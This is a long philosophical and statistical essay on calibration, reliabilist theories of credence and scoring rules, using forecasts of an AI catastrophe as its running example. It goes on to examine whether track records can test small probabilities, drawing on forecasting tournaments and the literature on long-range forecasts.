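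Ruth's credences show how one half of the proof works. She gives 0.10 to a catastrophe and 0.90 to a safe century. If we add nine imagined centuries to which she would give the same probabilities, and exactly one of the ten contains a catastrophe, both her credences match the frequencies. Martin needs 99 extra centuries for an exact match. A credence that is an irrational number, such as 1/√2, never matches exactly, but with enough centuries the gap can be as small as one likes.

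For the other half, suppose someone gives 0.10 to a catastrophe and 0.80 to a safe century. However many centuries she imagines and however they turn out, the shares of catastrophic and safe centuries add up to 1, while her credences add up to 0.90. At least one credence must therefore differ from the matching share by 0.05 or more.

Van Fraassen notes that Abner Shimony stated apparently similar results in a 1978 lecture, and Shimony published his own argument in 1988. In *An Adamite derivation of the principles of the calculus of probability* (1993), Shimony asks how Adam, with little experience of the world, could have known that reasonable degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. He doubts that Adam knew the betting argument, partly because of "the rarity of gambling in the Garden of Eden". Paul Weirich summarises Shimony's answer in *Calibration* (2009). Credences are meant to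 match a person's estimates of objective probabilities, and those estimates obey the axioms, so credences can succeed only if they obey the axioms too. Weirich thinks that, with a few revisions, this argument survives the objections to it.

### Why possible calibration is cheap

Neither argument helps us choose between coherent credences. Ruth and Martin are both potentially calibrated, and so is a man who assigns 99 percent probability to a catastrophe because of a dream. Even Ira, who in Beddor's example is certain that the moon is made of green cheese, passes the test, because it only requires him to imagine that the moon is made of green cheese.

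Van Fraassen offers potential calibration only as a minimal requirement. He thinks rationality leaves room for personal choice within its limits, and calls it "only bridled irrationality". Frank Lad (1984) reached a similar result in *The calibration question*. He defined calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and by his definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. He also argued that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event.

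One can doubt even the minimal requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a choice between £99 for certain and a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. Many people would sensibly take the £99, although this rules out the best possible result. Choosing credences can involve the same trade-off. Someone who gives 0.5 to a catastrophe and 0.4 to a safe century can never have both credences within 0.05 of the frequencies, but neither can be wrong by more than 0.6. Someone who is certain of a safe century might be exactly right or wrong by 1. If only closeness to the frequencies mattered, it would not be obvious why a cautious person must prefer to be certain.

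A reliabilist needs a stronger condition than van Fraassen's. Ruth's 10 percent must match the frequency that *would* occur in the possible cases, and something other than her own opinion must determine which cases those are.

### Replays, nearby worlds and other questions

One way to supply the cases is to imagine replaying the century many times from the state of the world on some date, with chance events turning out differently, and counting how many replays contain a catastrophe. The result depends on the starting date. A replay from 1950 might produce quite different AI systems, or none, while almost every replay from the last day of 2099 would end as the original century did.

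Replays test Ruth's number but not how she reached it. Suppose a catastrophe occurs in a tenth of the replays, and she said 10 percent only because she misread a table. Her number matches the frequency, but she could easily have misread the table differently and said 40 percent. Dunn's theory deals with such luck by counting nearby worlds where the same process produces a judgment, since the accidents that affect her judgment also vary across those worlds.

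The remaining approach is to keep the world as it is and consider other questions that the same process would answer. Tang describes a weather forecaster who makes one prediction and dies, but who would have made the same predictions as a well-calibrated colleague if he had lived. One might think that his only forecast was as well justified as the colleague's forecast for that day. The extra cases are different days with different weather, not repetitions of one day. As Dawid points out, calibration, unlike the frequency definition of probability, does not require repeated trials under constant conditions.

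### Hájek's objections to imagined frequencies

Replays come closest to hypothetical frequentism, the view that the probability of an attribute in a reference class is p if and only if its relative frequency would approach p in an infinite sequence of members of the class. Hájek defines the view this way in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* and argues against it. Van Fraassen also rejects it. In *Relative Frequencies*, he writes that the idea that probability is a limiting frequency "cannot be true", although he thinks that the statistical theories of physics are only about actual frequencies.

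One of Hájek's objections is that there is no fact about what the infinite sequence would be like. Suppose each replay of the century really has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The share of catastrophes might approach 10 percent, approach some other figure, or never settle. Even an unbroken run of catastrophes is possible. Its probability is zero, but so is that of every other particular infinite sequence. A frequentist can reply that the share would almost certainly approach 10 percent, but this reply relies on the chance that the frequency was supposed to explain. A reliabilist who accepts such chances could leave out the replays and compare Ruth's credence with the chance itself.

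The frequency also depends on the order of the cases. In an infinite sequence where every tenth century contains a catastrophe, the frequency is 10 percent. Because neither catastrophes nor safe centuries ever run out, the same centuries can be rearranged so that the two alternate, which makes the frequency 50 percent. Possible centuries have no natural order, unlike actual coin tosses, which are ordered in time.

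Van Fraassen and Beddor both avoid the problem of order by using a finite set of cases. But possibilities often vary continuously, and then the proportion of cases with a given outcome depends on how one measures the possibilities. Suppose the possible cases differ only in how long developers test a new system, from one month to ten, and that a catastrophe follows if they test it for less than two. If one spreads the cases evenly over the length of testing, 1/9 of them, or 11 percent, contain a catastrophe. One can also describe the same cases by the speed of testing, meaning the fraction of the work done each month, which runs from 0.1 to 1. A catastrophe follows if the speed is above 0.5, so spreading the cases evenly over speed gives 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent.

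*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* answers Hájek by treating these frequencies as approximations. This defence is reasonable for a coin, because people can toss it thousands of times and an infinite sequence only extends what they can observe, but a single century provides much less to extend.

### When the truth is the same in every nearby world

Suppose, though, that nearby worlds can be counted. A further problem arises if the catastrophe depends on something that doesn't vary between them.

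Imagine that the outcome depends mostly on whether current training methods yield safe AI systems. If they do, a catastrophe happens in only 1 percent of nearby worlds, through war or misuse. If they don't, it happens in 91 percent. Whether the methods work is a matter of engineering, so the answer is the same in all nearby worlds, just as a bridge design that is too weak in this world is too weak in the worlds next to it. Ruth doesn't know the answer. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that the methods are unsafe, so her credence in a catastrophe is

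0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10

This is exactly what her evidence supports, but the truth-ratio in nearby worlds is either 1 percent or 91 percent, so 10 percent is wrong in both cases. For contrast, suppose a catastrophe depends entirely on a chance event with a probability of 10 percent, such as a rare hardware fault disabling a monitoring system at the wrong moment. The table gives each forecast's calibration score over nearby worlds, where lower is better.

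| What the catastrophe depends on | Share of nearby worlds with a catastrophe | Ruth (0.10) | Martin (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, which are safe | 1% | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Training methods, which are unsafe | 91% | 0.6561 | 0.8100 |
| Chance events | 10% | 0 | 0.0081 |

If the methods are safe, Martin's forecast is perfectly calibrated, even if he has the same evidence as Ruth and has misjudged it. If they are unsafe, the perfectly calibrated forecast is 91 percent, which neither of them gave. Ruth's forecast is perfectly calibrated only when the outcome depends on chance. In that case, the forecast of anyone who says 10 percent in every nearby world because of a recurring dream is also perfectly calibrated.

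The problem is clearest in mathematics. About a tenth of the calculated digits of π are 7s, so a credence of 0.1 that a particular uncalculated digit is a 7 seems beyond criticism. But that digit is the same in every possible world, so the truth-ratio is 0 or 1.

Beddor's theory has the same consequence for priors. He notes that if a proposition has the same truth-value in all the relevantly similar worlds, the most reliable prior credence in it is 0 or 1. His rule that an updating process must give the same credences on the same evidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the training methods are safe in all the relevant worlds. A process that gives a credence of 1 percent whatever the evidence then satisfies the rule. It also gets the best average score if the evidence doesn't help to predict the remaining catastrophes. Beddor also considers choosing worlds where conditions are normal for forming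 beliefs, but this doesn't help either, because normal eyesight and memory don't change whether a training method works.

Ruth can work all this out and still have good reason to say 10 percent. She expects a calibration score of

0.9 × 0.0081 + 0.1 × 0.6561 = 0.0729

for her own number, compared with 0.0810 for Martin's and 0.729 for a forecast of 91 percent. No other number has a better expected score. Like Joyce's estimate of 3.27 hits in ten at-bats, 10 percent is the best estimate of a quantity that can't equal it.

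Shimony's version of the argument allows for this, because it requires credences to match estimates of objective probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. But Ruth's estimate depends on her credence of 0.1 that the methods are unsafe, and the truth of that proposition doesn't vary between nearby worlds either, so the same problem arises when we ask whether this credence is reliable.

### Widening the set of worlds

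A defender of nearby worlds could say that the set of worlds was too small. Researchers might have adopted other training methods a few years ago, so worlds with different methods are further away but not absurdly remote. Beddor mentions in a note that a reliabilist could count all possible worlds and weight them by how close or normal they are.

Suppose that current methods are safe, and that researchers in the more distant worlds use other methods, half of which are unsafe. A catastrophe then happens in 1 percent of the near worlds and 46 percent of the distant ones. If the near worlds get 80 percent of the weight, the weighted share of worlds with a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46, or 10 percent, and Ruth is perfectly calibrated. If they get 90 percent of the weight, the share is 5.5 percent, halfway between her number and Martin's. If they get all of it, the share is 1 percent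 and Martin is perfectly calibrated. The idea of closeness does not determine which weights a reliabilist should use.

The distant worlds are also irrelevant, because Ruth is unsure whether the methods researchers chose are safe, not whether they might have chosen others. To represent her uncertainty, a reliabilist has to include every world that her evidence leaves open, even those where the same methods turn out differently. For uncertainty about a digit of π, these "worlds" would have to include mathematically impossible ones.

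Anyone who includes worlds with unsafe methods must again say how much each world counts. If the weights can be anything, every coherent credence is calibrated under some choice of them, and the standard is as easy to meet as van Fraassen's. Equal weights would bring back the demon worlds that Beddor wanted to exclude. The natural remaining choice is to weight each world by how strongly the evidence supports it. Worlds with unsafe methods then get a weight of 0.1, the probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and Ruth's credence is exactly right. But "reliable" now means "supported by the evidence", which may be a good standard for credences but is the kind of evidential standard that Goldman wanted to do without.

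### Counting other questions

The other way to avoid the problem is to vary the questions instead of the worlds. Suppose Ruth judges 50 experimental drugs and gives each a 10 percent chance of working. Whether a drug works depends on chemistry, so for each drug the truth-ratio in nearby worlds is close to 0 or 1. But if five of the 50 work, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated as a group. A credence of 0.1 that a particular digit is a 7 can be reliable in the same way, because about a tenth of the other digits are 7s. This standard uses actual truths and falsehoods, needs no weights for possible worlds, and assumes nothing about what the evidence supports.

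Hypothetical calibration requires a decision about which questions are enough like the one about AI. Tang's forecaster poses little difficulty, because further days of weather would have followed and his colleague's record shows how the same predictions turned out. Ruth's process might be described as "judging whether an untested technology is safe", "weighing arguments from experts who disagree" or just "forecasting". If the process is judging untested technologies, her forecast is reliable if a tenth of those to which she would give 10 percent turn out to be disastrous. If it is just forecasting, her record on elections and prices counts too, and 15 percent of her 10 percent forecasts on those subjects came true. This is the reference class problagain, applied to forecasts instead of events.

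Van Fraassen avoids the problem by letting the person's own credences determine which cases are alike. This suits his purpose of testing whether credences are consistent with one another. But if Ruth's own credences determined which questions resemble the one about AI, she could leave out every question that counted against her.

| Cases counted | What it means for 10 percent to be reliable | If current methods are safe in every nearby world |
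|---|---|---|
| Replays of the century | A catastrophe happens in about a tenth of them | Unreliable, if each replay starts after developers chose the methods |
| Nearby worlds where Ruth's process gives a verdict | Her process gives probabilities that match the frequencies there | Unreliable, if the process covers only this question |
| Worlds her evidence leaves open | Her evidence gives a catastrophe about a tenth of the total weight | Reliable, if she has judged the evidence correctly |
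| Other questions her process answers | About a tenth of the things to which it gives 10 percent are true | Reliable, if the process is calibrated on those questions |

Ruth and Martin could both meet the last standard while disagreeing about AI, even if they had the same evidence. Perhaps a tenth of the things that Ruth's process gives a 10 percent chance would happen, and a hundredth of the things that Martin's process gives a 1 percent chance would happen. Each number would then be reliable as the output of its own process.

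## Can a track record test small probabilities?

It takes many forecasts to check whether events that Martin gives a 1 percent chance happen 1 percent of the time. If he has given 1 percent to only 50 events, the most likely result is that none of them happened, whether his forecasts were right or ten times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Normal Tech essay that the problem is much worse, and that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events.

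### The argument that overestimates cannot be detected

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts the existential risk from AI at 1 percent and another who puts it at one in a million. They think that even if the first has the better track record, this gives us no reason to prefer the first forecaster's number. A forecaster who is slightly better calibrated on everyday events could score higher overall while overestimating very rare events by orders of magnitude, and they say no scoring rule penalizes this error adequately.

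Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters and a large supply of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An exact forecaster always states the true probability. A cautious forecaster does the same, except that she says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the exact one had a 95 percent chance of the better average score under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

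Reconstructing these numbers starts with the cautious forecaster's average loss. Her lower limit is ε = 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, her expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)². This happens on 1 percent of questions, so her average loss over all questions is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Under the log score, the same averaging gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck affects the scores far more than this. Someone who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Over all the questions, the variance of a single score is 0.25 under the log rule and 0.039 under the Brier rule. (Narayanan and Kapoor use roughly 0.1 for both.) If the two forecasters answer different questions, each has a separate run of luck, so the variances add. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean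 only 5 percent of the time, so the number of forecasts each must make is

N = 1.645² × 2 × (variance of one score) / (average loss)²

This comes to about 2 billion under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor get a hundred million and a trillion because they leave out the constants and use 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. Their assumptions therefore imply that the task is even harder than they say.

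### When both forecasters answer the same questions

The numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters in the thought experiment predict different sets of events. If both predicted the same events, they would get identical scores on the 99 percent where their forecasts agree, so luck on those events would not affect the difference between their scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but the calculation is short. Only the difference between the two scores on each question now matters, and it is zero unless p is below ε. Otherwise it depends on whether the event happens:

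| | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Exact forecaster gains ε² − p² | Exact forecaster loses about 2(ε − p) |
| Log score | Exact forecaster gains about ε − p | Exact forecaster loses ln(ε/p) |

Averaged over all the questions, the variance of this difference is about ε⁴/3 under the Brier score and ε²/4 under the log score. There is now only one series of differences, so the factor of 2 disappears:

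Brier: N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Log: N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The requirement falls by a factor of about 20,000 under the log score and about 20 million under the Brier score. The Brier score also loses its apparent disadvantage, because on shared questions the noise shrinks along with the tiny weight it gives to errors about small probabilities.

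These figures treat the total difference as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because very few of the rare events happen. Calculating directly from the possible numbers of events gives about 100,000 questions under the Brier score and 140,000 under the log score.

Only the questions with true probabilities below 1 percent help test the cautious forecaster. Out of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 are of this kind. Their average probability is half a percent, so about five of the events happen, whereas her forecasts imply ten.

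Seismologists already compare forecasts this way. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that divide a region into small cells and ask each competing model for the probability of an earthquake in every cell. In one example with 10,000 cells, one model gives each cell a probability of 0.001 and another gives a third of that, so they predict about ten and about three active cells. Serafini and colleagues prefer a model only if a 95 percent confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero. Under both the Brier and log scores, the higher forecast is preferred only if more than 12 cells are active, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 are. Even if the higher forecast were exactly right, more than 12 cells would be active only about 21 percent of the time. So the test is still hard with shared questions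 when the probabilities are this small and differ only by a factor of three.

### A direct test with 300 questions

The thought experiment also involves a much milder error than the one that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, which is saying 1 percent when the truth is one in a million. Because the true probabilities are spread evenly, half of those below 1 percent are above 0.5 percent, and only a tenth are below 0.1 percent. So when the cautious forecaster is wrong, she is off by less than a factor of two half the time, and by more than a factor of ten only a tenth of the time. The error Narayanan and Kapoor describe is much easier to catch.

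One can catch it by looking only at the events to which a forecaster gave 1 percent, instead of at overall scores. Suppose there are 300 such events, all independent, and none happens. If each had a true probability of 1 percent, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The table shows the probability of the same result if the true probabilities were lower.

| True probability of each event | Chance that none of the 300 happens |
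|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| One in a million | 99.97% |

The test will probably miss a twofold overestimate, but it will usually detect a tenfold one and almost always detect a 10,000-fold one.

The test could also decide between the two forecasters in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, if one had given a probability of 1 percent to each of 300 events and the other had given one in a million to each of the same events. If none happened, the evidence would favour the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. If at least one happened, it would favour the higher forecast by more than 3,000 to 1. The test would even expose a forecaster whose excellent scores on elections hid a habit of misjudging rare events, because it excludes the election questions.

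It takes about 3/p events without a single occurrence to cast this much doubt on a forecast of p. That means 29 events for a forecast of 10 percent and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. Confirming that a forecaster is right to say one in a million would take millions of events, because a few hundred non-occurrences are almost equally likely whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

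Quite a short record can therefore test Ruth and Martin's disagreement. Suppose Ruth gave a probability of 10 percent, and Martin 1 percent, to each of 30 independent events. If none of the events happened, the record would favour Martin by about 17 to 1. If three happened, as Ruth would expect, it would favour her by about 76 to 1.

### The shortage of questions

A person who answered four rare-event questions a week would have answered about 1,000 in five years. The statistical obstacle can be overcome, but suitable questions are scarce.

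Few forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated long-term risks in 2022, can be scored yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, but only 38 near-term questions had answers by mid-2025 that the institute could score. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's shorter account, adds that many questions concerned low-probability events that did not occur. Even if someone had given 1 percent to an event in each of the 38 questions and none had happened, the result would have been unremarkable, because it would occur 68 percent of the time if 1 percent was right and the events were independent.

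Waiting longer provides more outcomes, but slowly. *Long range subjective probability* covers geopolitical forecasts about things that rarely change, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. A forecaster who learns from 25-year questions will get very few rounds of feedback in a career.

The events also have to be independent, or nearly so. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether each of 300 banks will fail this year, and all of them will fail if there is a general crisis but none will otherwise. If the crisis has a probability of 1 percent, then 1 percent is the right forecast for every bank, yet in about 99 years out of 100 no bank will fail. The 300 questions then provide no more evidence than one.

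Finally, the questions have to resemble the one that matters. Three hundred forecasts about whether a head of state will die in office could show that Ruth overestimates such deaths. They would be weaker evidence about whether she overestimates the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the rarity of the events, the lack of a reference class and the long wait for results as separate barriers to measuring skill. Rarity is the easiest to deal with, since careful question-writing can largely overcome it for ordinary rare events.

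### Does the log score reward erring high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage people to overestimate the probability of rare events. They point to the log score's infinite penalty for giving probability 0 to something that happens, and conclude that a rational forecaster who has only a range of estimates for AI risk should report a number near the top of that range.

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to an event that happens, and some people regard this as a merit. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low from extremely low probabilities, because it makes forecasters think hard before stating one. But the penalty is finite for any probability above 0. If a forecaster says one in a million and the event happens, her log score is −13.8, compared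 with −4.6 for someone who said 1 percent. She would have made up that difference if each of them had stated the same probability on about 900 earlier questions and none of those events had happened.

For forecasts close to the true probability, the answer depends on how one measures error. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared pairs of forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. He proved that the forecast closer to one half, which for a rare event is the one that is too high, gets the better expected log score. The two forecasts get the same expected Brier score. Under the spherical score, another proper rule, the forecast that is too low does better.

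With small probabilities, however, people usually care about ratios. Here are the average losses when the true probability is 1 percent:

| Forecast | Error | Loss under the log score | Loss under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Half a point too low | 0.0019 | 0.000025 |
| 1.5% | Half a point too high | 0.0010 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1% | Ten times too low | 0.014 | 0.000081 |
| 10% | Ten times too high | 0.071 | 0.0081 |

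Suppose an event's true probability is 1%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for a forecast half a percentage point too low is about twice the penalty for one half a point too high. But the penalty for a forecast ten times too high is about five times the penalty for one ten times too low, and under the Brier score it is a hundred times as large. A forecaster who is unsure of the order of magnitude therefore has no general reason to choose the larger number.

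She should report the mean of her range. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of some event is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The mean is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1 percent, and reporting it maximizes her expected score under any strictly proper rule. Under the log score, she would expect to lose 0.069 by reporting 10 percent, the top of her range, but only 0.016 by reporting 0.1 percent.

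Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that proper scoring rules elicit the mean, but they suggest that the median, here 0.1 percent, may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a forecaster's true belief. The mean is still the calibrated forecast, even though it can be much higher than the median when a range covers several orders of magnitude. If she is rightly uncertain in this way about 1,000 events, about 11 of them will happen, while a forecast of 0.1 percent implies only one.

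Some scores do favour errors in one direction, but they are improper. Seismologists have used a "parimutuel gambling" score, which treats forecasts as bets against one another. Serafini and colleagues tried it on their 10,000 cells, comparing each model with a reference forecast that was five times too high. When the true probability was 0.001, the score favoured the correct model less than one time in 10,000, and about 33 percent of the time it favoured the model whose forecast was a third of the true value. The Brier and log scores avoid this bias towards forecasts that are too low.

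### How people state small probabilities

If people overestimate rare events, the cause may be how they use numbers more than how judges score them. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes evidence for this from a public survey linked to the XPT. Several hundred people recruited online first gave their probabilities in the ordinary way. Their median was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

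The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving examples of events with known low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They requested answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2 percent.

Karger's explanation is that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. They have had little practice with such small probabilities because few things in daily life are that rare. A person who thinks only in whole percentages also can't give a probability between 0 and 1 percent, so they behave much like Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious forecaster. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist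 about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 percent.

1 in 30 million was not necessarily the better answer. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so they could not tell which change affected people's answers, and the examples may have led people to give estimates that were too low. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very small.

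The respondents' knowledge of AI hardly changed between the two rounds, so the survey does show that their numbers depended very little on it. For a reliabilist, answering in percentages and answering in odds after seeing examples are two different processes, and at most one of them can be reliable on this question. The result may not carry over to people with more practice. When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts.

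People can also underestimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. Hearing the figure for lightning led her to raise her estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the answer of about 1 in 50,000. In the three-year geopolitical tournament, the slight overconfidence was greatest among the most confident forecasts, so events that people considered nearly impossible happened somewhat more often than they expected.

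Researchers can test ways of asking people for small probabilities by using events with known frequencies, such as causes of death. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low probabilities than others, though Karger did not know whether later results would confirm this. He also suggested moving to harder questions in stages, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. That question has a base rate, but technology could change it.

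## From many small questions to one large question

Suppose Ruth passes every test that her settled questions allow. She is calibrated, she discriminates well, and a few hundred questions about rare causes of death show that her small probabilities are about right too. A listener who wants to rely on her 10 percent for an AI catastrophe still has to get from "calibrated on these questions" to "trustworthy on that one". He needs at least four further premises:

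- The same process produced both kinds of forecast. If Ruth forecasts elections from polls and past results, but forecasts AI by weighing abstract arguments, her election record tests a different process.
- She has similar evidence. Pollsters have published figures before thousands of elections, so she can know how far to trust polls. Nobody knows how often arguments about advanced AI turn out to be right.
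- The forecasts cover similar time spans. Most of her settled questions took less than a year, while this one runs to 2100.
- She gets similar feedback. After a bad month of election forecasts she can correct herself, but she will never learn how her forecasts of AI catastrophes turned out.

### The election forecaster and the aliens

In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor test the inference with an extreme case. A forecaster with a highly accurate record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record would not make anyone more confident of a landing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI catastrophe is also so unlike anything people have forecast before that no record is evidence of skill at estimating its probability.

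The alien case is convincing, but it violates several premises at once. The forecaster has no evidence, so her announcement cannot have come from the process that turned polls into good election forecasts. She might instead have pointed to a strange radio signal and given a landing a probability of 1 in 1,000. A listener could reasonably take that forecast more seriously than the same number from a stranger, because her record suggests that she doesn't usually overrate weak evidence. If Ruth has studied the arguments about AI as carefully as she studies elections, her forecast is more like this second case.

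Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training in combining information and avoiding biases improves geopolitical forecasts, but they doubt that any training helps where there is little useful evidence. An election forecaster who lacks evidence about a particular race can still stay calibrated by stating the base rate, but Ruth has no known base rate for AI.

### If bias varies between subjects

A simple model shows how much a record is worth if it carries over only in part. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, has log-odds of −2.2. If a forecaster says b about events that happen with frequency r, her bias is

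ln[b/(1 − b)] − ln[r/(1 − r)]

A bias of 1 means that a forecaster's odds are 2.7 times too high. Ruth gave 10 percent to events that happened 15 percent of the time, so her bias was −0.46. The optimistic pundits who gave 65 percent to scenarios that occurred 15 percent of the time had a bias of 2.4.

Suppose Ruth's bias averages 0 but varies from one subject to another, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If she says 10 percent on a new subject, the log-odds of the matching frequency are −2.2, give or take 1. The frequency therefore has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 4 and 23 percent, and a 95 percent chance of lying between 1.5 and 44 percent. For Martin's 1 percent, the two-in-three range is 0.4 to 2.7 percent. A listener with no other information who hears Ruth say 10 percent should have a credence of about 13 percent, because the range extends further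 above 10 percent than below it.

So far the listener knows that Ruth's bias averages 0. In practice he has to estimate the average from her record. If the record covers K subjects with n questions on each, the variance of his error on a new subject is about

1 + (1 + v/n)/K

The first 1 is the variation between subjects, which affects the new subject however long the record is. The rest is his uncertainty about her average bias. The noise in measuring her bias on one subject is v/n, where v is about 4 for events with roughly even chances. The table shows what a report of 10 percent means after he corrects it for the average bias he found.

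| Record | Total questions | Two-in-three range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 subject, 100 questions | 100 | 2.6% to 32% |
| 1 subject, 10,000 questions | 10,000 | 2.6% to 31% |
| 10 subjects, 10 questions each | 100 | 3.7% to 24% |
| 100 subjects, 100 questions each | 10,000 | 3.9% to 23% |

A hundred questions spread over ten subjects are more informative than 10,000 on one subject. Only records on several subjects can also show how much her bias varies between subjects. If the standard deviation of that bias turned out to be 0.3, the range would shrink to 7.6 to 13 percent. But if it is 1, no record on other subjects can narrow the range beyond 4 to 23 percent.

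The model also applies to Ruth and Martin's disagreement about AI. If they have the same evidence and unrelated biases of this size, the chance that they would differ by as much as they do is about one in eleven. A listener who trusts them equally could average their log-odds, which gives a probability of 3.2 percent.

All of this assumes that AI is a typical new subject, drawn at random from the same collection as elections and prices. Under the same assumption, if the election forecaster gave an alien landing a 90 percent chance, the model would put the matching frequency between 77 and 96 percent. Nobody would accept that, so nobody thinks a standard deviation of 1 is large enough for unsupported claims about unprecedented events. AI may also need a larger standard deviation than elections do, and we cannot learn how much larger from a record on elections.

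### Good forecasters over a few months

The best evidence that forecasting skill carries over to new questions comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team whose well-calibrated forecasters Moore and colleagues studied over three years. Forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were not much more accurate or better calibrated than the others, so the skill does not seem to have depended on specialist knowledge of each topic.

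The skill also lasted from one year to the next. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project put 60 of the best forecasters from its first year, the top 2 percent, into five teams for the second. Their scores on the 114 new questions did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. These superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin, though part of their lead may have come from working together.

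Conditions were nearly ideal for the inference from old questions to new ones. The questions came from the same sponsor and stayed open for about three months on average. Forecasters could update as often as they liked, and they regularly saw their scores. The sponsor avoided events with a probability below 10 percent or above 90 percent, which it considered too easy. Ruth's 10 percent is at the edge of that range, and Martin's 1 percent is far outside it. Outcomes that the forecasters called certain happened only 84 percent of the time.

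The superforecasters were also much more accurate near the end of a question than at the start. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, they averaged 0.25 for forecasts in a question's first week and 0.07 for those in its last. Untrained people working alone did worse in both weeks, averaging 0.46 and 0.26. By the last week, forecasters had most of the relevant news, which someone forecasting events in 2100 does not have.

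### Forecasts over decades

Records of longer forecasts are scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from them. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Muehlhauser adds that most Good Judgment Project forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

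Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later provided better evidence in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to borders. The scores in the table are averages over the three time spans.

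| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Brier score, experts | Brier score, others | Resolution, experts | Resolution, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the other forecasters on their own subject, mainly because they were better at telling the countries apart. Specialists in borders had no such advantage. On both subjects, experts and others had calibration scores of 0.002 or 0.003, so forecasts over decades can be well calibrated. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Also, 65 percent of the answers were 0, and because forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percent, Martin's 1 percent would have been recorded as 0 too.

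The forecasts also suggest that bias varies between subjects. On average, the forecasters overestimated the probability that nuclear weapons would spread and underestimated the probability that borders would change, although the underestimate was statistically clear only over five years. A listener who lowered their border forecasts because of their record on nuclear weapons would have made the border forecasts worse.

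In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is more like the one about AI because it concerns a catastrophe with a very short history.

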